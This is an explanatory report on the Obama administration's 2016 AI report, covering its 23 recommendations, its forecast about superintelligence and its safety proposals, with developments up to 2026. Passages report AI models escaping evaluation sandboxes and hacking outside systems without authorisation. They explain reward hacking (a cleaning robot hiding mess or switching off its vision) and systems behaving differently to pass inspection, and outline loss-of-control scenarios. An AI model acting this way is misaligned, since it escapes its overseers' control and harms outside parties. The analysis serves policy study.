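# The Obama administration's 2016 report "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"

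## Who wrote the report, and what did it recommend?

The White House released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (the "October report") on 12 October 2016, a hundred days before President Barack Obama left office. The report surveys the state of artificial intelligence (AI) at the time, the uses the government saw for it and the problems it raised, and ends with 23 recommendations, most of them for federal agencies. The White House released a plan for federally funded AI research (the "research plan") alongside it, and a third document, on automation and the economy (the "December report"), on 20 December. The October report came out the day before Obama was due to discuss AI at the White House Frontiers Conference in Pittsburgh, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

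### How the report came about

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) did most of the work on the report. The US executive branch coordinates science policy through the NSTC. OSTP advises the president, and its director also manages the NSTC.

In early May 2016 Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, announced four public workshops on AI and a public report later that year. His announcement, reprinted in Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016), also introduced a new NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Its members were to watch for technical advances in government, industry and other countries, and to get agencies to use AI in public services before the administration ended. Felten and Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National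 Institute of Standards and Technology, co-chaired the subcommittee, and Terah Lyons, a policy adviser at OSTP, was its executive secretary. It included twenty departments and agencies, from the Central Intelligence Agency to the Social Security Administration, and seven White House offices.

The four workshops became five, each with OSTP as a host:

- 24 May, Seattle: law and governance, with the National Economic Council and the University of Washington.
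- 7 June, Washington, DC: AI for social good, with the Association for the Advancement of AI and the Computing Community Consortium, a body that speaks for academic computer scientists.
- 23 June, Palo Alto: emerging topics and benefits to society, with Stanford University.
- 28 June, Pittsburgh: technology, safety and control, with Carnegie Mellon University.
- 7 July, New York: social and economic impacts, with the National Economic Council and New York University.

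More than 2,000 people attended in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. OSTP also issued a request for information, a public call for written comments, which closed on 22 July. It drew 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies, and OSTP published them all on 6 September (Felten and Lyons, 2016, *Public Input and Next Steps*). FedScoop's *Experts*, a news story on the responses, reported that several commenters wanted the government to educate the public about AI and to set an ethics policy for its use.

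The Computing Community Consortium both co-hosted a workshop and submitted one of the 161 responses. Consortium staff member Wright and former chair Hager (2016) wrote with satisfaction in *White House OSTP Report* that the final report included all the themes of their workshop.

The subcommittee drafted the report, and the NSTC's Committee on Technology reviewed it and concurred. John Holdren, the director of OSTP and Obama's science adviser, signed the cover letter with Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer.

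### What the subcommittee meant by AI

The subcommittee did not adopt a single definition of AI, since practitioners don't agree on one and people tend to regard a problem as routine data processing rather than AI once it has a well-known solution. It distinguished between Narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, such as translation, image recognition or playing a strategic game, and General AI, a notional future system whose behaviour would appear at least as intelligent as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. All AI in use in 2016 was Narrow AI, and nearly all the recommendations concern it.

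Most of the recent progress came from machine learning, in which a computer works out a rule from examples. In an older approach, the "expert system", programmers interviewed specialists and wrote their rules into software. The October report gives the example of a company that wants to catch fraudulent logins. The company gathers past login attempts, each marked with hindsight as honest or fraudulent, and splits them into a training set and a test set. It chooses a model, which is a mathematical rule with adjustable numbers called parameters, possibly many millions of them. It also chooses an objective function, which scores each setting of the parameters higher if it fits the training set and if the rule is simple. Training is the search for settings that score well. The company then tries the model on the test set to see whether the rule holds for logins that weren't used in training.

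Two weaknesses of the method matter for the recommendations. First, a trained model can fail in ways nobody expects. For example, researchers could make images that look like random noise to a person but that an image model labels, with high confidence, as a particular object. Second, people can inspect every number inside a model but still find it hard to explain its answers, because there are too many numbers to interpret.

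### The 23 recommendations

| No. | Who was to act | What they were to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Public and private institutions; federal agencies | Look for socially useful applications of AI; release government data for training AI, in open formats |
| 3–4 | Federal agencies; the NSTC subcommittee | Build up agencies' ability to use AI; form a network of AI practitioners across government |
| 5–6 | Agencies, above all those that regulate | Bring senior technical experts into rule-making; use staff exchanges to widen expertise |
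| 7–9 | The Department of Transportation; the government as a whole | Share more safety data; build an automated air traffic system; keep adapting the rules for self-driving cars and drones |
| 10–12 | The NSTC subcommittee; the government; industry | Monitor AI progress at home and abroad |
| 13–14 | The government; NSTC subcommittees | Give priority to basic research; study the supply of AI workers |
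| 15 | The Executive Office of the President | Publish a report on automation and jobs by the end of 2016 |
| 16–17 | Agencies that use AI to decide about people, or fund others to do so | Check that the systems work and are fair |
| 18–19 | Schools and universities; AI and safety professionals | Teach ethics with AI; develop AI safety engineering |
| 20–21 | The government | Write a strategy for international engagement; work more closely with foreign partners |
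| 22 | All agencies concerned with AI or cybersecurity | Plan for the effect of each on the other |
| 23 | The government | Complete a single policy on autonomous weapons |

Only recommendation 15 had a deadline, and none of the recommendations specified an amount of money. The White House met the deadline by releasing *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) eleven days early. It is harder to judge whether the other recommendations were carried out, because many are mildly worded (agencies "should explore", institutions "should consider").

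Recommendation 3 responded to a gap in research funding between agencies. The National Institutes of Health had a research budget of more than $30 billion, while the Department of Labor, which might have used AI to retrain workers, had $14 million. The subcommittee cited a "digital tutor" as an example of what Labor was missing. DARPA, the military research agency, had sponsored this software to teach Navy recruits computer administration. In an evaluation, recruits who had trained with it often outperformed Navy experts with seven to ten years of experience. The subcommittee wanted independent randomised trials to confirm such results, and it suggested that other agencies create research arms modelled on DARPA.

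Recommendation 14 called for a study of the workforce's diversity as well as its size. Women made up 18 percent of US computer science graduates, down from 37 percent in 1984, and 13.7 percent of participants at one of the largest AI research conferences of 2015.

The subcommittee did not propose a new regulator or an AI statute in any of its 23 recommendations. Within days, Quartz reporter Dave Gershgorn wrote in Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016) that the administration had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators and was not pushing for broad regulation.

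### Regulation: start with the rules that exist

Under the subcommittee's approach to regulating products that contain AI, a regulator first weighs the risks that AI adds to a product against those it removes. If existing rules already cover a risk, the regulator checks whether they are adequate and adapts them if they are not. Where the changes would raise compliance costs or slow a useful invention, the regulator looks for a way to reduce that cost or delay without making the product less safe or the market less fair.

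This was close to what public commenters had advised. According to the subcommittee's summary, they generally held that broad regulation of AI research or practice "would be inadvisable at this time", and that agencies could adapt existing rules as needed. The subcommittee did not report how many commenters held each view, though, and the comments are weak evidence of what the wider public wanted, because they came from 161 people and organisations who chose to write in, including some companies with products to sell.

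Self-driving cars are an example of this method. On the first step, the benefits seemed to outweigh the risks, because experts expected automated cars to eventually become safer than human drivers and perhaps prevent most of the tens of thousands of deaths on US roads each year. On the second, the country already had a regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which set safety standards for manufacturers and could recall dangerous vehicles.

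The old rules had never had to deal with a driver made of software. Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, so a car that handles ordinary traffic has proved very little about its safety. Suppose it drives perfectly except in one odd situation that comes up every 10 million miles, and somebody dies in one out of five such cases. That makes two deaths per 100 million miles, twice the human rate, and most test drives would never reveal the flaw. The subcommittee's own examples of unusual situations are more everyday. A good driver will cross a double yellow line to avoid a crash or pass a double-parked car, but a program that simply obeys every traffic law will not.

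Machine learning makes it harder to show that a car is safe, because models are most reliable on cases that resemble their training data, and that data contains few rare cases. Airlines had long pooled their incident records, but carmakers had no comparable system. Only fatal accidents were reported consistently, and states and localities collected data on other accidents in their own ways or not at all. Without shared records of near misses, each company has to drive more miles to show that its cars are safe. Recommendation 7, probably the most practical on the list, therefore calls for more data sharing.

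The Department of Transportation had already begun adapting regulation to automated vehicles. On 20 September 2016 it issued a Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, which included a 15-point safety assessment for manufacturers and a model policy for the states. The policy also set out how NHTSA could use its existing powers, for instance by exempting unusual designs for testing, and discussed new powers that the agency might seek later.

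In August 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule allowing commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds, by day, at up to 400 feet and within sight of a licensed operator. The rule banned flights over people. The FAA planned to relax these limits as it gathered evidence of safe operation. It had opened six test sites to supply that evidence but had announced no clear path to fully autonomous flight.

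This approach requires a regulator with existing rules to adapt. Cars and aircraft had one, but no agency like NHTSA regulated software that scores defendants for a county court. For such software, the subcommittee turned to the government's power as a user and funder of AI.

### Fairness in decisions about people

Several workshop speakers had cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which presented evidence that a commercial risk-scoring tool used by some judges was racially biased. One explanation is that a model trained on biased past decisions will repeat them. The subcommittee discussed a less obvious explanation in more detail, to counter the belief that an algorithm is biased only if its developers are.

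The report's example came from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. An online service trains a model on a large set of names to detect false ones. The model learns that a first name that occurs only once in the data is more likely to be false. This rule works for the population as a whole, since people who invent names tend to choose fanciful ones. In a made-up population of 10,000 honest users, 9,900 belong to a majority whose parents choose evenly from 500 first names, and 100 belong to a minority whose parents choose evenly from 500 different ones. Each majority name occurs about twenty times, so the rule flags almost nobody in the majority, but it flags about 82 of the 100 people in the minority. The minority is worse off only because it is small, even though the data represent the population correctly, both groups are equally honest and have equally varied names, and the developer meant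 no harm.

The service might not notice, because those 82 errors affect less than one percent of the honest users and a test of overall accuracy would come out well. The subcommittee cited a real case, a photo-captioning model that had done well in general testing but labelled some close-ups of dark-skinned faces "gorilla". At the Pittsburgh workshop, Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, recommended listing the bad outcomes that could occur and building a separate test for each.

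Recommendation 16 told agencies that use AI in consequential decisions about individuals to take "extra care" that the systems are effective and fair, and to verify this with tests and evidence. Recommendation 17 applied the same idea to state and local governments through the terms of federal grants, and added that the results should be sufficiently transparent. Recommendation 18 called for teaching ethics, with the caveat that good intentions are of little use to an engineer without the technical means to act on them.

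By 2026, the government had gone beyond the first of these recommendations, a request for extra care, and set AI governance requirements for civilian agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, refers to these existing requirements, which are in memorandum M-25-21 from the White House budget office. Their existence does not prove that any given agency has tested its tools well.

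The direction of AI policy in national security is in dispute. NSPM-11 replaced President Joe Biden's memorandum NSM-25, which stressed human rights, civil rights and privacy, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) dismissed the Biden memo as outdated and full of "ideological mandates". The new memo does require agencies' use of AI to respect civil liberties and privacy law, but EPIC complains that it gives agencies little guidance on how to comply. The relevant passage supports that complaint, since it states the duty and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for it, but leaves the method to later guidance.

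### International work, cybersecurity and weapons

The two international recommendations were mostly about organising work already under way. US officials had discussed AI with Japan, South Korea, Germany, Poland, Britain and Italy, and the subject had come up at the United Nations and the G7. But the government lacked a common strategy and a list of topics. The State Department expected the list to include privacy, the safety of self-driving cars and long-term employment.

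Recommendation 22 covers both the use of AI to defend computer networks and the security of AI systems themselves. In August 2016, DARPA had held the final of a contest between autonomous systems built to find and repair software flaws before an attacker could exploit them. AI systems can also be attacked, so their builders need security specialists. Securing them has since become a programme of its own. In NSPM-11, the White House gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to draw up baseline security practices for AI and to form partnerships with willing companies against threats including "malicious distillation", the copying of a model by training another on its outputs.

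The Defense Department already had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 of November 2012. It neither bans nor encourages weapons that select and attack targets on their own, but it requires senior officials to review and approve such a weapon before formal development starts and again before the military fields it. The directive binds only that department. The United States was also taking part in talks on lethal autonomous weapons under a UN-backed treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where governments could not agree on what the term covered. Some applied it to remotely piloted drones, and the United States objected because a human controls those directly. Others wanted to require "meaningful human control", which in the subcommittee's view nobody had defined. The United States held that any weapon, autonomous or not, must comply with international humanitarian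 law, which requires its users to distinguish civilians from combatants and not to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Recommendation 23 was to complete a single government-wide policy on autonomous weapons, consistent with that law.

Ten years later, autonomous weapons policy was back with the Pentagon. NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defense secretary, 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. The update has to fit the memo's general AI policy, which applies across the national security agencies but contains nothing specific to autonomous weapons. The memo refers to "applicable laws" but never uses the words "international humanitarian law". The memo falls well short of what the subcommittee had asked for. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National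 Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observed that the memo places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, where the 2012 directive had also put the decision.

The dispute over definitions has also continued. "No one can agree" on what autonomous weapons are, according to the summary of *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). Meanwhile, the military has started to organise around these weapons. On 30 September, Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wanted a twelfth combatant command for autonomous warfare. By 2 December, the planners had their first deadlines, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

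## Why did the report say superintelligence should have little effect on policy?

Early in the October report, the NSTC's Committee on Technology devoted half a page to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It concluded that long-term concerns about such systems "should have little impact on current policy".

The concerns start from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which people build an AI that can design better AI, the better AI designs one that is better still, and after enough rounds the machines are far more intelligent than humans. If people could no longer understand or control them, and the machines ran many critical systems, humanity could lose control of its future or even die out. The National Science and Technology Council also described a more positive view, which it attributed to many researchers, that AI systems would work as people's assistants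 and teammates and that people would design them to be safe. In a footnote, it added that such rapid growth might not be possible, and that machine intelligence could instead keep rising gradually after it passed the human level. Gradual growth would give people more time to respond, but it would still lead to superintelligence.

The committee agreed with the consensus among private-sector experts that General AI was at least decades away. It also argued that the right federal policies for the near to medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. In its view, the best way to build the capacity to handle larger risks was to address the security, privacy and safety risks that already existed, while investing in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The committee thought it prudent to give "some attention" to the possibility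 of harmful superintelligence, but said this should not be the main driver of AI policy.

### The 20-year forecast

In their cover letter, John Holdren and Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed humans in broadly applicable intelligence within 20 years, or by October 2036. Ten weeks later, in the opening letter of the White House's December report, they and three other senior officials called it only "unlikely". The two sentences are otherwise almost identical, so the difference may have been an edit rather than a change of mind.

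The main reason for the forecast was that researchers had tried for decades to reach General AI by extending Narrow AI, with little success, and each application seemed to need its own methods. The committee also pointed to a history of excessive optimism. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay humans at chess within ten years, but that took forty years.

A record of bad forecasts is a reason to doubt predictions that General AI is far off as well as predictions that it is near. The committee cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin flip. It also noted that expert estimates for the arrival of General AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and the earliest of these fell within 20 years of the report.

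In a later chapter, the committee cited a survey in which half the respondents thought General AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040, which fits poorly with the cover letter. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had put their questions to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. They asked in what year the probability of "high-level machine intelligence" would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, assuming science continued without major disruption. They defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could also answer "never". The table gives the median year for each group.

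| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
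| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People at the general intelligence conferences, who were committed to building such systems, heavily influenced the 2040 date because they supplied 72 of the 170 replies. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made this criticism in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) and counted only the 29 most-cited authors as leading experts. Sceptics may also have declined to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied. Only three answered, and their replies gave no sign that those who hadn't taken part expected later dates.

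Leaving out the enthusiasts reduces the conflict with the cover letter but does not remove it. If the probability rises in a straight line between the 10 percent year and the 50 percent year, it reaches about 41 percent by 2036 for all respondents and about 28 percent for the most-cited authors. These are rough estimates based on medians, but few people would call a 28 percent chance "very unlikely".

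Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A machine that can do most professions need not match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, so someone could consistently expect such a machine by 2036 and General AI much later. The committee also called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain" and considered such surveys useful mainly when repeated over time. It therefore did not contradict itself outright, but Holdren and Smith were more confident than their report's evidence allowed.

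The committee's summary of Müller and Bostrom's survey left out respondents' views on how high-level machine intelligence would affect humanity in the long run. On average, respondents gave a 31 percent probability to a bad or extremely bad outcome, including 18 percent for an existential catastrophe. The most-cited authors gave lower probabilities, 21 and 8 percent.

### Would the right policies be the same?

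Even a sound forecast does not show that a danger should have little effect on policy. Suppose a restriction costs $10 billion a year and would prevent a loss of $10 trillion if a dangerous system appeared that year. The restriction is worth having if the chance of such a system is above one in a thousand, and most people would call a chance that small very unlikely. The philosopher Huw Price discussed the stakes in a comment to OSTP. His comment is one of several in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the long-term dangers of AI. Price recalled that the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about "ultraintelligent" machines decades earlier, had guessed that such a machine might be worth a million times as much to the economy as John Maynard Keynes. Good added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning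 that the effect might be hugely good or hugely bad.

The committee therefore needed a reason to think that waiting was safe. If General AI is decades away and people will see it coming, the government loses little by putting off burdensome restrictions, and in the meantime it can take steps that are useful with or without General AI. Better computer security, for example, protects an ordinary company's translation software as well as a system that would be catastrophic in the wrong hands. Technical experts in government and research on how to make AI reliable are also useful in both cases.

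Some proposals from the 2020s still fit this description. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments adopt reporting requirements for frontier AI developers and protect employees who report risks to public safety or national security. These measures would help against more ordinary dangers and would not be a large burden if the fears about superintelligence proved false.

Other proposals make much less sense without the fears about superintelligence. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan for the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown", so that developing superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. The plan's supporters have some reasons that don't depend on losing control of AI, since they also hope to limit job losses and the concentration of power. But a government that expected only better chatbots would be very unlikely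 to negotiate inspections with a rival just to protect jobs.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a law for the leading laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), and its parts differ in how much they depend on the fears:

- Risk assessments and outside testing would be useful for ordinary harms too.
- A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one is aimed at the loop behind the intelligence explosion. If no such loop is possible, the wait is almost pure cost.
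- Government power to block risky training runs is harder to place. If a model can do harm only after its release, a regulator can step in at that point. The power is needed if a model can be dangerous while still in the laboratory, and that doesn't take superintelligence: Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) mentioned cases of AI agents that had gone rogue and hacked outside systems.

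By 2026, beliefs about the danger were plainly affecting which policies people wanted. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so safety measures could catch up. The next day, President Trump said that "negative forces" were warning of "things that won't happen", and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China, according to the Associated Press' *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, sees a similar divide among optimists about the technology. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, he wrote that some expect AI to do all human cognitive labour soon, while others think this is impossible or won't take the idea seriously.

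The committee may still have been right about 2016, because it limited its claim to the near and medium term. It didn't say how long that was, but ten years is a fair reading. A regulator with the power to stop dangerous training runs in 2016 would probably have found none. The claim was weakest for measures that take a long time to prepare. Governments need years to agree on a treaty and work out how to verify compliance, so they have to start before the danger is obvious. In 2016, only people who took the fears seriously had much reason to start.

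The committee's preference for present risks still has defenders. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argued in *The AGI Mythology* that talk of artificial general intelligence gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems already affecting people. A government with enough staff could pay attention to both present and future risks, but the committee was writing for agencies that were short of AI experts.

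### How people reacted in 2016

Even MIRI welcomed the report. It called the report "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI reasonable, mainly because the White House had acknowledged the debate about AI risk and supported longer-term research. MIRI's own advice had been similar. Nate Soares, its executive director, had told OSTP that broad regulation wasn't justified because experts were too uncertain about the future of AI and the near-term benefits were too large. He also wanted policymakers to discourage a race by encouraging developers to cooperate across companies and countries. The committee did not go that far, and the case for doing so rests mostly on the long-term danger.

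Several other commenters wanted the government to play down superintelligence. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), said that most AI researchers were sceptical about it and that false perceptions of threat should not hold back research. He cited no survey in the excerpt that MIRI published. He still asked the government to consider limits on the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, such as high-speed trading.

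Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, argued that officials should avoid alarming language as long as nobody could quantify the risk. He said "fanciful doomsday scenarios" belonged in novels and school debating clubs. But a risk can be large even if nobody can reliably quantify it.

Soares's comment shows that the researchers he spoke for were worried about machines pursuing the goals people have given them too well, when those goals are not quite what people meant. Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce traced the fear of rogue AI to the belief that machines could become sentient and acquire a will of their own, but that was not these researchers' concern.

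Businesses disagreed. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that the benefits of Narrow AI were self-evident but a general system had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". MIRI chose these excerpts because they dealt with safety and long-term outcomes, so they don't show how opinion divided among all 161 responses.

Two computer scientists reviewed the published report and came to opposite conclusions. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard mocked a line in which the committee said that many people had compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. He thought a better comparison was the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He argued that because the mind has a physical basis, technology will eventually produce better brains than ours. In his view, people will then be able to buy intelligence, the rich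 will use it to become richer, and everyone else will be unable to follow the most important policy debates. He suspected that the officials knew this and didn't want to alarm the public, but he offered no evidence.

Hibbard's argument is about what will happen eventually, and the committee did not deny that General AI was possible, so he did not refute its forecast. His policy proposals are a stronger objection. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and he wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems around the world, as it does with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Transparency would have been useful anyway, as he showed with the example of Volkswagen, which had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software. But a worldwide detection effort would have been hard to justify in 2016 without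 fears of superintelligence, so it is difficult to reconcile with the committee's claim that the right policies were "almost exactly" the same whether or not those fears were justified.

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, thought that the committee had "wisely" ignored the singularity, the point at which machines overtake people. In his *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”* (2017), he called the successful AI programs of the day "idiot savants" and saw no sign that progress on general AI would improve in the foreseeable future. But he complained that the committee had not explained the difference between narrow and general AI to the public, because people naturally assume that a program that is world-class at Go could at least cope with driving a car. The complaint is a little unfair, since the committee had warned against this inference,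 though only in a footnote.

### What Obama thought

On the day the report came out, Wired published a conversation about AI between Obama and Joi Ito, then the director of the MIT Media Lab. According to MIT News, Obama was guest editor of the magazine's November issue and personally chose Ito for the conversation, which Wired's editor-in-chief, Scott Dadich, moderated.

Obama's position was close to the committee's. He distinguished specialised AI from general AI and thought the world was "still a reasonably long way away" from general AI. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He said that international norms and verification for cybersecurity, and for AI in particular, were at an early stage, and that the line between offence and defence was blurred (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016). He also said that most people were worrying about their jobs, not the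 singularity.

Obama saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. He thought that if it was three or five decades away, or might never come, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do. He said Elon Musk was among those who had raised the subject with him. Musk later said he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama to urge regulation of AI, as Mollman reported in *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’* (2023).

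Ito was more concerned about the people building AI than about superintelligence. In an excerpt that Cammozzo (2016) posted as *Obama in Conversation With MIT’s Joi Ito*, he said that most of them were young white men who were more comfortable with computers than with people. He said many of them felt that if they could create a general AI, nobody would have to worry about "messy stuff like politics and society". Ito wanted to build society's values into AI, and he preferred the term "extended intelligence" for machine learning that adds to human abilities. He later called the singularity a religion in *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future*. This criticizes the believers' motives but doesn't settle how capable AI will become.

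Obama has since become more worried. In remarks that the Obama Foundation published in *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead*, he called for a public regulatory structure and listed safeguards for AI agents among the issues to organise around. At a private fundraiser on 10 September 2026, he said AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it". He urged Democrats to start a public debate if they won the House, and wanted the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI safety and the economy. He still expects large benefits, such as faster drug development, if people manage AI well, and he has talked with Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, according to Сизов (2026) in *Обама закликає демократів мати «чіткий план» захисту штучного інтелекту*.

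Obama doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction in the published quotations, so they don't show that he now expects either. But his timetable has changed. In 2016 he was content to leave the problem of general AI to later generations, and in 2026 he wanted a plan for AI safety from the next presidential candidates.

### The forecast after ten years

The forecast covers the 20 years to October 2036, so nobody can yet say whether it was right. But the main reason the committee gave for it has not held up. In 2026 a single language model can translate, write software, interpret images and prove theorems. Developers achieved this largely by training one general kind of model on far more data with far more computing power, rather than inventing a separate method for each task. The committee had described the gap between Narrow AI and General AI as "a broad chasm", but much of the progress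 since then has come from making narrow methods broader.

This doesn't mean that General AI has arrived, and many experts still expect a long wait for the most demanding versions of it. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of prediction.

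Those dates are weaker support for "at least decades" than they seem, because the bar in the institute's question is higher than the committee's. General AI only has to match a person, while the institute asked about AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every such field. A system could meet the committee's definition years before it met the institute's. The December wording, "unlikely", is still a defensible forecast for 2036. "Very unlikely" was too strong for the evidence available in 2016, and it is harder to defend now.

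## What did the administration propose to do about AI safety?

The Obama administration set out its proposals on AI safety in two documents, neither of which imposed requirements on companies. In the October report, the NSTC gave a standard for when an AI system is safe enough to use and discussed how officials might tell if General AI was approaching. In the research plan, a separate task force listed safety research for the government to fund, including work on software that rewrites itself.

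### Justified confidence

AI experts at the 2016 workshops said that worries about safety and control were among the main obstacles to using AI in the real world. The National Science and Technology Council responded that if practitioners cannot reach "justified confidence" that a system is safe and controllable, it "cannot and should not be deployed". The council didn't say how much risk was acceptable or who should decide, and most software had no regulator to enforce the rule.

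The council thought the hard part was moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory, where developers choose what it encounters, to the "open world", where it will encounter objects and situations that nobody planned for and must handle them safely.

The council assumed that a system would enter the open world when somebody decided to deploy it. Ten years later, some systems have done so before that decision. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar testing incidents. A rule about deployment does not address harm that a model causes while its developers are still testing whether it is safe.

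### Five problems with a cleaning robot

For the technical problems, the council relied on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper that Dario Amodei and five co-authors published in June 2016. Amodei had spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans houses, and the council quoted its list of five problems:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. If its score depends only on dirt and speed, a broken vase costs it nothing. The designers could add a penalty for vases, but they can't list everything in a house that the robot should leave alone.
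- Reward hacking: the designers reward the robot when it finds no mess, so it switches off its vision, covers the mess with something it can't see through, or hides from people who might point out more. It gets a perfect score and the room stays dirty.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. It could ask the owner about every object, but then it would save the owner little work. It has to learn the right behaviour from occasional checks.
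- Safe exploration: the robot learns by trying things out. It can safely experiment with ways of mopping, but not with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned on factory floors may be dangerous in an office.

The council summed these up as the problem of giving machines common sense, and said researchers were making slow progress on it. That description fits the electrical outlet example, since a robot that understood electricity would keep the mop away from the outlet, but it fits reward hacking poorly. A robot could understand very well what its owner wants and still cover up the mess if doing so earns the reward, and more knowledge might even help it hide the mess better.

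### A mature field of safety engineering

In Recommendation 19, the council called on AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". It said engineering fields develop in three stages. First, talented amateurs build things on intuition. Then skilled practitioners use accepted rules of thumb to make products for sale. In the mature stage, educated professionals work from established theory. Most engineering fields had reached this last stage, but AI was still partly an art. The council thought AI developers could learn from the makers of aircraft, power plants, bridges and vehicles.

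They could, for example, learn verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. If the specification for the cleaning robot is "no visible mess", a robot that throws a rug over the mess passes verification but fails validation.

Another was how to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, the maker of an office cleaning robot might list the ways the robot could injure someone. For electrocution, the maker would describe the sensor that detects outlets, the switch that cuts the power if the sensor fails, and the results of tests on both. A safety case makes the developer responsible for showing that the system is safe, so critics don't have to prove that it is dangerous. It is a practical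 way to meet the council's standard of justified confidence.

Commenters disagreed about how far the methods of other industries would carry over to AI. In the excerpts MIRI published, Stephen Smith of the AAAI wanted the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering. He thought losing control of an AI system was "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system. Andrew Critch, a researcher at MIRI, expected very capable systems to find clever ways around their constraints. He wanted AI researchers to think more like computer security specialists, who often spend much of their development time trying to break into their own systems. He said machine learning researchers did this less because in their field it is often quicker to build something and see what happens.

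Smith's view is reasonable for a system that fails by accident, such as a drone that loses its signal. Critch's advice is the better guide for a system that can exploit flaws in its own scoring, because such a system might behave differently in order to pass an inspection, which a bridge can't do. The council took up Smith's discipline in recommendation 19 but attached no funding to it.

### How officials were to notice General AI approaching

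Obama himself saw some prudence in looking for benchmarks of general intelligence, and the council had asked researchers what those might be. It received three kinds of answer:

- A single system succeeds at broader and less structured tasks. The example was a robot as capable as a person at the full range of routine housecleaning.
- A single method takes over a range of applications that previously needed several.
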